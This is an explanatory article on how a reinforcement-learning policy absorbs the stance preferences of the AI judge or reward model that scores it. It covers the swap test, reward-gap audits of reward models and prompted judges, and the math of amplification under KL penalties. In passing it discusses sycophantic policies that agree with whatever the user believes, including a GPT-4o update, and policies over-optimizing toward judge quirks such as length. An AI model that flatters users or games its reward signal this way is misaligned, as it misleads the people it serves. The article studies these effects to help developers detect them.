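# How models trained on an AI judge's rewards come to share the judge's opinions

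## How an AI judge's opinions can enter the model it trains

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on scores that another AI model gives its answers. The model being trained is the *policy*. It defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt, and training changes those probabilities. The model that scores the answers is the *judge*. It may be an ordinary chat model with grading instructions or a *reward model*, which developers train on comparisons between answers to score each answer with a single number. The policy learns to produce answers that score well. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to answers on one side of a disputed question, the policy can learn to favor that side as well as to be accurate and clear, as the developers wanted.

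A judge's "opinion" here means only a regular difference in scores of this kind. Nothing below depends on whether a judge believes anything.

### Why AI models do the judging

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can compare the result of a calculation with an answer key or run tests on a piece of code. But much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts asking who is president with choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish. For the poems, developers need a stand-in for human taste, and at first they paid people to compare pairs of answers.

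In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labelers with an AI model for the labels about harm, and introduced the term RLAIF. Their assistant wrote two responses to a prompt. A separate feedback model then read the conversation, both responses and one principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and chose between the responses. The probabilities it assigned to each became the label. They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

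The method spread largely because AI comparisons cost less than human ones. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. That difference matters a great deal for opinions, because a single judge brings the same leaning to every comparison. A thousand human labelers disagree with each other about most political questions, so their leanings partly cancel, though how far depends on who they are.

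*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes human or AI feedback as still the main way to train models when nobody can check their answers directly. Many developers now give the AI judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular prompt. In the version described in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights. A rubric reduces the influence of the judge's opinions but doesn't eliminate it, because a criterion such as "represents the evidence fairly" leaves the judge much more to decide than "mentions the effect on new construction" does.

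Contested subjects come up in this kind of training. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it uses reinforcement learning to reward its Claude models for responses closer to a set of written character traits, some of them about political even-handedness.

### One training step

Take the question "Should the city adopt rent control?" and a *starting policy*, the model as it stands just before training against the judge, that supports and opposes rent control equally often. The judge prefers the supporting answer in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, meaning pairs that match in length, evidence and care and differ only in stance. (Showing a judge many such pairs is also, roughly, how one would discover the preference.)

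In each training step, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each one, for example from 0 to 9. Some set-ups keep fractional scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, so if the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score is 7.5. Slight preferences that rounding would have hidden then reach the policy.

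The scores still have to become an instruction to raise or lower each answer's probability. A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares the answers to one prompt with each other: it subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more probable and answers with a negative result less so. Here is an invented group in which the supporting answer wins 10 of the 16 possible pairings, counting ties as half, which is close to the judge's 60%:

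| Stance | Judge's scores | After GRPO's standardization | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 8, 7, 7, 5 | +1.60, +0.44, +0.44, −1.90 | +0.58 |
| Oppose | 7, 7, 6, 6 | +0.44, +0.44, −0.73, −0.73 | −0.58 |

The step makes two of the opposing answers more likely and one of the supporting answers much less likely. Nobody reading through it would notice a political lesson, yet the sums differ, and over many such groups the policy moves toward support. Because of the division, only relative scores count, so the push would have been just as strong if the judge's scores had differed by tenths of a point instead of whole points.

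What holds the policy back is the *KL penalty*, a cost for moving its answer probabilities away from those of the starting policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity that training maximizes as

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. β is the *optimization strength*. A larger β gives the penalty less weight, so training pushes harder toward reward. (Lambert and many others use β for the weight on the penalty itself, so a large β in their notation means weak optimization.) If the mix of answers within each stance stays the same, the KL term is 0.02 for a move from an even split to 60% support, 0.19 for a move to 80%, and 0.69 if opposition disappears altogether. The penalty depends only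 on how far the probabilities have moved, so a change of political stance is penalized as much as an improvement in quality that moves them equally far. Some developers omit the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues did so by default because including it did not improve performance.

A judge can also steer answers without any training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. When one answer is supporting, the other is opposing, and both are of equal quality, the user sees the supporting one 60% of the time. The policy changes only if developers then fine-tune it on the winning answers, a method known as rejection sampling.

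A judge's preference of only 60% can still have a large effect on the model it trains. In one version of their method, Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason in writing before it chose, which pushed its labels close to 0% or 100%. Models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%. The resulting policy still became considerably less harmful than the one they started from. The effects of weak labels can add up when most of them favor the same side, and with strong enough optimization, a 60% preference in the judge can become nearly 100% support in the model.

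### The swap test

Suppose the judge favors support, and the policy goes from 50% support to 80% during training. To show that the judge's opinion caused the shift, we have to compare this result with where the policy would have ended if the judge had held the opposite opinion and nothing else about the judge or the training had changed. This comparison is called the *swap test*. In this example, the swapped judge prefers the opposing answer in 60% of pairs of otherwise equal answers.

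The *judge-caused shift* is the part of a policy's change in stance that would have been different under a judge with a different opinion. If training against the swapped judge also ends at 80% support, the judge's opinion explains none of the change, however closely the judge and policy agreed in the first run. If it ends at 20%, the opinion explains all of it. If it ends at 60%, something common to both runs pushes toward support, and the judge's opinion explains only the 20-point difference between them.

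*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model against five different judges with the same rubrics, and the finished policies differed noticeably in quality. So the choice of judge matters. But the five judges differ in ability, in their preference for length and presumably in much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of an opinion. The swap test reverses only the stance preference. That is hard to do with a real judge, and much of the difficulty in the subject comes from finding good substitutes for the test.

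The test also separates the judge-caused shift from several things that resemble it.

**Agreement with the user.** A *sycophantic* policy agrees with a tenant who writes, "I think we need rent control, don't you?" and also with a landlord who writes the reverse. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy by how strongly an answer endorses the stance that the prompt conveys. The judge that trained such a policy rewards agreement, so reversing the judge's own view on rent control would change neither answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces a well-known case, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in part to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The bare question about rent control is a better test for an absorbed opinion because it conveys no stance. An audit that used prompts written mostly by tenants' groups could easily mistake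 sycophancy for such an opinion.

**Copying the judge's style.** Judges often reward length. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as judge, 97% of the trained policy's answers ran into a 4,000-character limit, against about 4% before training. Length itself favors neither side of a question such as rent control, but if the policy's supporting answers tend to be longer than its opposing ones, rewarding length will also raise support. Support will rise just as much if the judge's opinion is reversed, so the swap test counts this effect as style. People who talk to the finished model still get a one-sided answer, but the remedy is different because the developers have to correct the reward for length.

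A policy may already hold an opinion before the judge scores anything, because of the text it learned from in pretraining or the example answers it imitated in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If it supports rent control in 70% of its answers both before and after training with the judge, that training didn't change its level of support. A judge with no leaning on an issue can also make a policy express an existing leaning more often. Suppose a policy usually declines to take sides, but supports rent control in 70% of the answers where it does take one. A judge that rewards decisive answers could raise support for rent control to 70% of all answers.

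Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses, and that these rankings can be used to train later Claude models. A judge and a policy from the same developer have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may agree about rent control, for example, before the judge has scored any of the policy's responses. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the policy got its opinions from the judge.

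### Why contested questions are the hard case

A judge that prefers wrong answers in arithmetic is easy to catch, because the trained model's accuracy falls when checked against an answer key. Shapira and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from bias in a reward learned from preferences. Where the reward is supposed to track correctness, a bias in it is a mistake in the specification, whereas a reward learned from preferences carries the leanings of whoever supplied the preferences. Their measure of sycophancy relies on prompts that imply a false belief. No such set of prompts exists for the question of whether a city should adopt rent control. Economists can test particular claims about rents or construction, but the answer also depends on how much weight one gives to present tenants against future ones.

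So a policy that has drifted to 95% support may have made no error that a benchmark would count. Each answer can be accurate, fair in tone and well argued. The drift shows only in the proportions across many answers, so someone who reads one or five is unlikely to notice it.

The usual sign that training has gone too far may also be absent. In ordinary over-optimization, as Lambert describes it, the judge's reward keeps climbing while an outside measure of quality levels off and then falls, so developers know to stop. When the policy drifts toward the judge's opinion, the reward climbs as it would if the policy were improving, and no outside measure has to fall.

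Testing the finished policy with the same judge can't reveal the drift, because a judge that shares the opinion will score the drifted answers as good. In *Judging the Judges*, for example, GPT-4o-mini was one of the five training judges and also graded the medical answers of all the finished policies. A different judge helps only if it has a different opinion, and human graders who favor rent control may also find the answers supporting it better argued. Detecting the drift requires having a grader other than the judge label which side each answer takes, without rating its quality, and counting those labels over many answers.

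## Measuring which opinions a judge rewards

Before training a model, developers can find out which opinions a judge favors by examining its scores. Asking the judge for its opinion tells them little. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini whether atheists or Jews are more moral, and it declined to compare them. But when they had it rate the persuasiveness of single sentences from 1 to 7, it gave "Atheists are moral" a 5 and "Jews are moral" a 2.

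An audit therefore gives the judge texts to score and infers its leaning from the scores. The choice of texts strongly affects the result. Two audits that included the reward model UltraRM-13B reached conclusions that look contradictory.

### From a preference to a reward gap

An audit should produce a *reward gap*: the average reward for answers taking one stance minus the average for matched answers taking the other. With a reward model, the auditor just subtracts one average from the other. A judge that only picks winners yields a percentage, which the auditor has to convert. The standard conversion is the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models on comparisons. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as

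exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)).

Only the difference between the two rewards affects this probability. If p is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the supporting answer, solving for the difference gives

reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The judge in the rent control example picks the response supporting rent control in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, so its reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

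| Judge picks support | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.201 |
| 60% | 0.405 |
| 70% | 0.847 |
| 90% | 2.197 |

How far such a gap moves the policy depends on the optimization strength, which needs a calculation of its own.

The conversion between probabilities and score gaps works for a reward model trained on an AI judge's comparisons, like the one Bai and colleagues trained. Such a model would score supporting answers about 0.405 higher if it learned the 60% preference accurately. The conversion doesn't work for a judge that gives marks from 0 to 9, because a gap of 0.4 is four tenths of a mark and doesn't correspond to a probability. GRPO standardizes the scores of the answers to each prompt, so an auditor of such a judge should also report the gap as a fraction of the usual spread of those scores.

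An average preference can hide a larger gap. Suppose the judge picks support 90% of the time when the question is about present tenants and 30% of the time when it is about new construction, and half the pairs are of each kind. Overall, it picks support 60% of the time, which converts to a gap of 0.405. But the gaps for the two kinds are 2.197 and −0.847, which average 0.675, and a policy trained on this judge would learn to favor support on questions about tenants and disfavor it on questions about construction. It is safer to convert the rate for each kind of question separately.

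Small audits are also imprecise. With 100 independent pairs, a measured preference of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 70%, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate. With 400 pairs, the interval is 55% to 65%, which corresponds to a gap between 0.21 and 0.61. These intervals assume the pairs are independent, so ten rewordings of one argument don't count as ten pairs.

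### Matched pairs of political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, scored 13,855 pairs of short political statements, which they released as the dataset TwinViews-13k. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo with instructions to keep the two similar in style and length. Two of the researchers read random samples and found that every statement they read took a position that belonged to its side. The team also had a small language model classify all the statements. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal and the right-leaning statements a 65% probability of being conservative, so the right-leaning half was somewhat less clear-cut.

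The researchers first tested three existing reward models, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects, all trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements a higher average reward than right-leaning ones. This lean, measured as the difference in mean reward divided by the pooled standard deviation, was greater in the larger models. But the models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

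To test whether reward models favor left-leaning statements because of the tastes of the people who labeled the preference data, Fulay and colleagues trained new models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: claims about entities in Wikipedia (FEVER), science questions (SciQ), questions designed to draw out false answers (TruthfulQA), and 4,000 plain facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of the open model Pythia on each dataset, and in 11 of the 12 cases, left-leaning statements still got higher rewards on average.

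The 11 cases arose even though the researchers had removed, before training, the political content they found in the truthfulness data. A keyword search followed by manual checks had found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets.

Style was another possible cause. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", a reward model could learn to give negation lower scores, which would also lower the scores of right-leaning statements. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the facts written by language models, it leaned the same way as the full reward models, which makes style a likely cause there. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to theirs. Most of the reward models' lean remained unexplained.

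The lean also varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues fit a regression with a general political lean and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives these estimates, where a negative number means higher rewards for the left:

| Topic | Existing reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Gun control | −0.72 | −0.05 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
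| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the order within each column can be compared. Taxation is the only topic here on which both sets of models favored the right, and they did so only slightly. On the death penalty, only the truth-trained models favored the right. A developer who knew that a judge leaned left overall would still have to test it separately on rent control, since that question is partly about tenants and partly about markets.

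Matched pairs come close to the comparison made in training, where answers to the same prompt compete, but the two statements may differ in more than their politics. In one TwinViews pair, the left statement promises that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right statement complains that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that scored optimistic sentences higher would favor the left one even if it had no political preference. A better test for rent control would use two complete answers to the same question, with the same number of arguments and equal confidence, plus a third that takes no side. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used left, right and balanced answers in this way to check its own judges. If the judge prefers the balanced answer to both of the others, training will push the model toward neutrality, and a test with only two stances would miss that.

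### Survey questions

Statements from the left and right show which side a judge favors, but not whose opinions its rewards resemble. Elle studied this with seven open reward models and 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, for which the answers of 60 demographic groups are known. The reward model scores each answer option in turn. A softmax then converts the rewards for one question into shares that add up to 1:

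share of option = exp(reward of that option) / sum of exp(reward) over all options.

With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so a gap of 0.405 gives shares of 60% and 40%.

Elle then compares these shares with the answers people gave. For ordered options, such as "very good" to "very bad", Elle uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. Elle divides this distance by its maximum (the number of options minus one), subtracts the result from 1 and averages over questions to get an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match. For unordered options, Elle uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them.

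Here is an invented question about rent control with two invented groups of people:

| Option | Judge | Divided group | Supportive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 30% | 22% | 60% |
| Support | 27% | 28% | 30% |
| Oppose | 23% | 28% | 8% |
| Strongly oppose | 20% | 22% | 2% |
| Distance from judge | – | 0.17 steps | 0.81 steps |
| Alignment with judge | – | 0.94 | 0.73 |

In the real data, how well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset of conversations with people in many countries, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best. The models differed less in which groups they matched better than others. They matched people from the American South with less formal education best, and groups with more extreme ideologies were among those they matched less well. The average correlation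 between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was much higher for income (0.91) and political party (0.83) than for education (0.42) or region (0.45), so the result about Southerners with less formal education depends on two of the traits for which the rankings were less similar.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of a person to the prompt, telling the model to answer as a member of a group, or including a question and answer that revealed the group. None of these methods reliably brought the rewards closer to the group's opinions, and most models matched the groups better without them. The effect sizes were 0.06 to 0.15. A developer probably can't correct such a reward model by telling it whose values to apply.

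One advantage over asking chat models the same questions is that a reward model can't refuse or give an invalid answer. But the survey format is unlike anything the policy will write. Elle used one layout for the main experiments and tested alternatives on only one question, where the ranking of rewards was stable.

### Why the two audits seem to disagree

Fulay and colleagues found rewards that favored the left, while Elle found rewards that best matched the opinions of less-educated Southerners. They audited mostly different reward models, but that can't fully explain the difference in results, because both audits included UltraRM-13B. The audits also used different materials and measures. TwinViews contains political slogans, while the Pew questions also cover science, personal relationships and whether robots will take people's jobs.

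More important, resembling a group is different from favoring its side. The judge in the invented example above gives higher rewards to support, as a matched-pair test would show, but its alignment score is highest for the divided group. When a reward model's scores for the options are close together, the softmax makes its opinions look evenly spread, so it resembles whichever people are most divided. This may have contributed to the poor fit of the more ideological groups in Elle's data, although testing this directly would require rescaling the rewards and repeating the comparison.

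The matched pairs are better for predicting which way training will push a policy, while the survey method is more useful for finding out whose views a judge leaves out.

The opinions that chat models express also depend on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with their votes on 48 Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but cast mostly centrist votes, and a model's position on one didn't predict its position on the other. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the referendums, which looks like an aversion to change. A judge with the same tendency would seem to oppose rent control if every question asked about adopting it. An auditor can check for this by also asking whether a city that already has rent control should abolish it.

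### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Matched pairs and surveys can reveal only the opinions that the auditor thought to test. *Exhaustive token search* lets the auditor look for opinions without a list of issues. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The auditor asks an open question, has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and examines the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

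For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", one reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and another to variants of "Freedom". The same developer trained both on the same preference data. They differed in their *base model*, the language model each started from, which was Google's Gemma for the first and Meta's Llama for the second.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this contrast was general. They gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the worst thing instead of the best, and compared how the models ranked words from a psychologists' dictionary of *agency* (such as success and ability) and *communion* (such as love and friendship). The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked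 communion words higher. The averages differed by 0.40–0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a medium effect. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

Gemma and Llama showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before instruction training, so the reward models probably inherited it from pretraining. To see how long the difference lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference was greatest at the start, shrank during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same.

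More data reduced the difference between Gemma and Llama, but in runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, it took about 100,000 to largely remove it. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, leaned even further toward communion than Gemma and still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another group's reward models, trained on more than 630,000 pairs, still showed a striking difference between Gemma and Llama. Those models kept the part of the base model that generates text, and their training included a term to preserve it, which may have preserved the leaning too.

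Pretraining may therefore explain the lean that Fulay and colleagues couldn't, but this hasn't been shown, since agency and communion aren't the same as left and right. A preference for the word "Freedom" also doesn't show whether a judge would side with landlords who want to be free to set rents or with tenants who want to be free from eviction. The method is best for finding leanings to test properly with full answers. It also gives developers a reason to audit again when they change a judge's base model, even if they keep all the preference data.

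### Prompted judges on contested arguments

The reward models that Fulay and Elle audited are old, and many developers now use a prompted chat model as the judge. Zahraei and colleagues had 15 such models rate how persuasive arguments were, with instructions to ignore whether they agreed. In the starkest example, a model gave 1 out of 7 to "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and 6 to "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19". Human raters gave both a 1, because neither sentence contains an argument.

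Every judge scored harmful claims lower than their negations, by an average of 0.78 points for the small model Qwen3-4B, 2.51 for DeepSeek v3.2 and 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B, with the other judges between the lowest and highest of these. GPT-4o-mini also scored well-written essays 2.76 points lower when they argued for the harmful conclusion, even though their structure was the same. Llama-3.1-8B scored them only 0.24 points lower, so the choice of judge makes a large difference.

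These gaps concern harmful and false claims, such as those about bleach, where a judge arguably ought to prefer the truth, so they don't tell us how large a gap to expect on rent control. To separate belief from truth, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's rating of how persuasive it found the bare claim that he is honest rose from 1 to 6. A version trained on 836 critical documents instead gave a 7 to the claim that he is a criminal. Those are extreme cases, and the average shifts the researchers report were mostly between 1 and 1.7 points.

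This is close to the judge's half of a swap test, with one model given two opposite opinions, though the two versions also had different training methods and lengths. Still, the opinions are about a fictional man, so neither can be right or wrong, and the experiment shows that a belief alone can change how a judge marks an argument.

Telling the judge to ignore its own agreement didn't solve the problem. None of four prompts removed the bias on harmful and false claims. Explicit instructions to be independent made it worse in 35–43% of conditions, and asking for written reasoning made it worse in 40%. But *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made judges more resistant to every bias it tested, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a certain position. Both findings can be true because reasoning may help a model detect padding but also let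 it argue from its existing opinions. An auditor shouldn't assume that a reasoning judge is politically neutral just because it ignores length.

A prompt can shift a prompted judge more easily than it can shift Elle's reward models, although the shift may not be the intended one. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave judges a few worked examples before they marked answers to questions about videos. The judge's acceptance rate was 20–30 percentage points higher than that of human raters when most of the examples showed acceptances, but stayed close to the human rate when most showed rejections. The experiment did not involve opinions, but a prompt whose examples all happen to approve of one side could plausibly bias a judge in a similar way. An audit should therefore use the exact prompt, examples and rubric that the judge will have in training.

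### Controls for length, order and quality

A difference between a judge's scores for supporting and opposing answers shows an opinion only if the answers are otherwise equal, because judges react to many things besides stance. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, remained highly susceptible to several of them. A judge that agrees closely with human raters can still have such biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four judges it compared favored longer answers, and warned that accuracy figures can hide such differences.

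**Order.** A judge that compares two answers may favor whichever comes first. Suppose it picks the supporting answer 72% of the time when that answer is first and 48% of the time when it is second. The average is 60%, as in the running example. An auditor who always put the supporting answer first would report a gap of 0.94 instead of about 0.4. Showing the judge every pair in both orders avoids this error. Some pairs should also be repeated unchanged, because a judge that gives different verdicts on identical input can seem to be reacting to order. Shi, Ma and colleagues tested 15 judges for both kinds of inconsistency in a separate paper also called *Judging the Judges*. A judge that scores each answer alone doesn't need the order test.

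**Length.** *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models favor longer answers much as prompted judges do. Cutting every text to the same length can make one of them read badly, so it may be easier to write a long and a short version of each answer and pair the long version of each with the short version of the other. Suppose the judge picks the supporting answer in 70% of pairs where it is longer and in 49% of pairs where the opposing answer is longer by the same amount. The corresponding gaps are 0.85 and −0.04. Their average, 0.40, is the effect of stance, and half their difference, 0.44, is the slightly larger effect of the extra length.

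The texts should also omit their writers' names. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's account of its research, reports that language models changed their assessment of identical texts once they were told who had written them.

**Quality.** This is the hardest to hold constant, because a judge's opinion may take the form of a view about quality. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, provide a useful model. They had 21 prompted judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. For each judge they fit a logistic regression that predicts the overall choice from the attributes. An auditor can adapt the idea by adding stance:

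log-odds of picking support = g + a × order + c × extra length + w × extra quality.

Order is +1 when the supporting answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. Extra length and quality measure how much longer and better the supporting answer is than the opposing one. The constant g is then the reward gap between supporting and opposing answers of equal length and quality, with the effect of order removed.

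The quality ratings in this formula shouldn't come from the judge. When two judges in the study by Cao and colleagues picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, but on only 64.2% of those about factual accuracy. A judge that favors rent control may well rate the supporting answers as more accurate, so controlling for its ratings would remove part of the opinion the audit is meant to measure. Better options are ratings from people on both sides of the issue and pairs of answers that draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

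The judge should also score a few hundred answers the starting policy wrote, with their differences in length and quality left in. Suppose supporting answers score 0.6 higher in this set, compared with 0.405 in the controlled pairs. Training will act on the full 0.6 gap, but only 0.405 would be attributed to the judge's opinion under the swap test.

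## Calculating how far training will enlarge a small preference

One can estimate how one-sided the trained policy will become by using the judge's reward gap and the optimization strength β. The estimate assumes that training finds the best possible policy. Real training falls short of that, so the policy will move toward the estimate but may not reach it exactly.

### The ideal trained policy

For any one prompt, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has an exact formula:

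new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting policy's answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the reward and put the result back into the training objective. For any policy, the objective then equals

(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ ideal policy).

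The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the ideal policy gets the highest value.

Now suppose that every supporting answer about rent control scores higher than its opposing counterpart by the same gap. Dividing the formula for supporting answers by the one for opposing answers removes Z and leaves

new odds of support = starting odds × exp(β × gap),

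where the odds are the share of supporting answers divided by the share of opposing ones. For the 60% judge, whose gap is 0.405, each unit of β multiplies the odds by exp(0.405), or 1.5. At β = 5, an even split becomes odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88% support.

| Judge picks support | Support before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
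| 70% | 50% | 70% | 99% | >99.9% |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

At β = 1, a policy that starts evenly split ends up with exactly the judge's preference. At higher β, it becomes more one-sided than the judge. If the judge were swapped for one with the opposite gap, the same starting policy would end at 12% support at β = 5 instead of 88%, and the whole difference would count as an effect of the judge's opinion in the swap test.

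The size of the shift depends only on the product of β and the gap, so a large enough β can turn any gap, however small, into a strong preference. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, cite a default penalty weight of 0.04 in Hugging Face's training library TRL, which corresponds to β = 25. At that β, if the rewards kept their original scale, a judge that picked support in 51% of pairs would move an evenly split policy to 73% support. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, say that a penalty weight of 0.001 effectively leaves a single solution.

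Without a KL penalty, each step of an idealized version of training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(step size × reward) and renormalizes. After many steps, the policy is the one the formula gives when β equals the number of steps times the step size, so longer training has the same effect as a larger β. Any constant reward gap eventually leads to almost 100% support for the higher-reward answer. A KL penalty stops the shift before that point, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

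### The covariance theorem

Real answers vary in reward within each stance too. Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this case. For any trait that has a value for each answer, ideal training changes the trait's average by

covariance(trait, exp(β × reward)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting policy's answers. The trait becomes more common if answers that have it tend to have a high exponential reward.

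They study agreement with a user's false belief, but their proof holds for any bounded, measurable trait, including whether an answer supports rent control. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that similar reasoning applies to an emotional style that human raters might reward when they work under stress.

For a stance, let the trait be 1 for supporting answers and 0 for opposing ones, and let p be the starting share of support. The theorem becomes

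change in support = p(1 − p) × (M for support − M for opposition) / Z,

where M is the average of exp(β × reward) among the answers with that stance. In the running example at β = 5, set the opposing reward to 0, since only differences matter. Then M is 7.59 for support and 1 for opposition, Z is their average, 4.30, and the change is 0.25 × 6.59 / 4.30 = 0.38. Support rises from 50% to 88%, as in the table.

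When β is small, the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × gap, where the gap is the ordinary difference in average reward. At β = 1 this gives a rise of 10.1 points, compared with the exact answer of 10.0. At β = 5 it gives 51 points, which would take support above 100%. So the average gap is enough to predict the effect of weak training, but predicting the effect of strong training requires the exponential averages.

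An auditor can calculate those averages from the same scores, once the starting policy has written a few hundred answers and the judge has scored them. The effective gap at a given β is (1/β) × ln(M for support / M for opposition), which replaces the constant gap in the odds formula. The estimate needs more answers at a large β because the highest-scoring answers dominate the averages. Shapira and colleagues also derive a corrective reward penalty from the effective gap.

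A reward model trained on the judge's comparisons keeps the judge's gap if the Bradley-Terry model fits them. Shapira and colleagues give a lower bound on the gap for when it doesn't. Suppose all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's probabilities are off by two percentage points on average. If the judge's average log-odds are 0.405, the gap is at least 0.405 − 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.18, so a reward model with this much error can weaken the judge's opinion but not remove it.

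### Reward noise

Most of the variation in a judge's scores comes from things other than stance, such as how well an answer opens or whether it rambles. In the ideal solution, these larger differences don't drown out a slight political preference.

Suppose each reward is the sum of a stance part, which depends only on the answer's stance, and noise, which has the same distribution among supporting and opposing answers. The exponential average for each stance is exp(β × stance part) multiplied by the average of exp(β × noise). The second factor is the same for both stances, so it cancels in the ratio. Training therefore multiplies the odds by exp(β × gap), even if the noise is ten times as large as the gap.

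Each training step uses only a few answers, too few for the noise in their rewards to cancel. Suppose the average reward gap between the two sides is 0.405, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and a group of eight answers has four on each side. The difference between the two sides' average rewards then has a standard deviation of 1.41. In about 39% of such groups, the answers that oppose the judge's opinion score higher on average, and the step moves the model away from that opinion. Over 1,000 independent groups, the standard error of the average difference falls to 0.045, about a ninth of the gap, so the overall direction is no longer in doubt.

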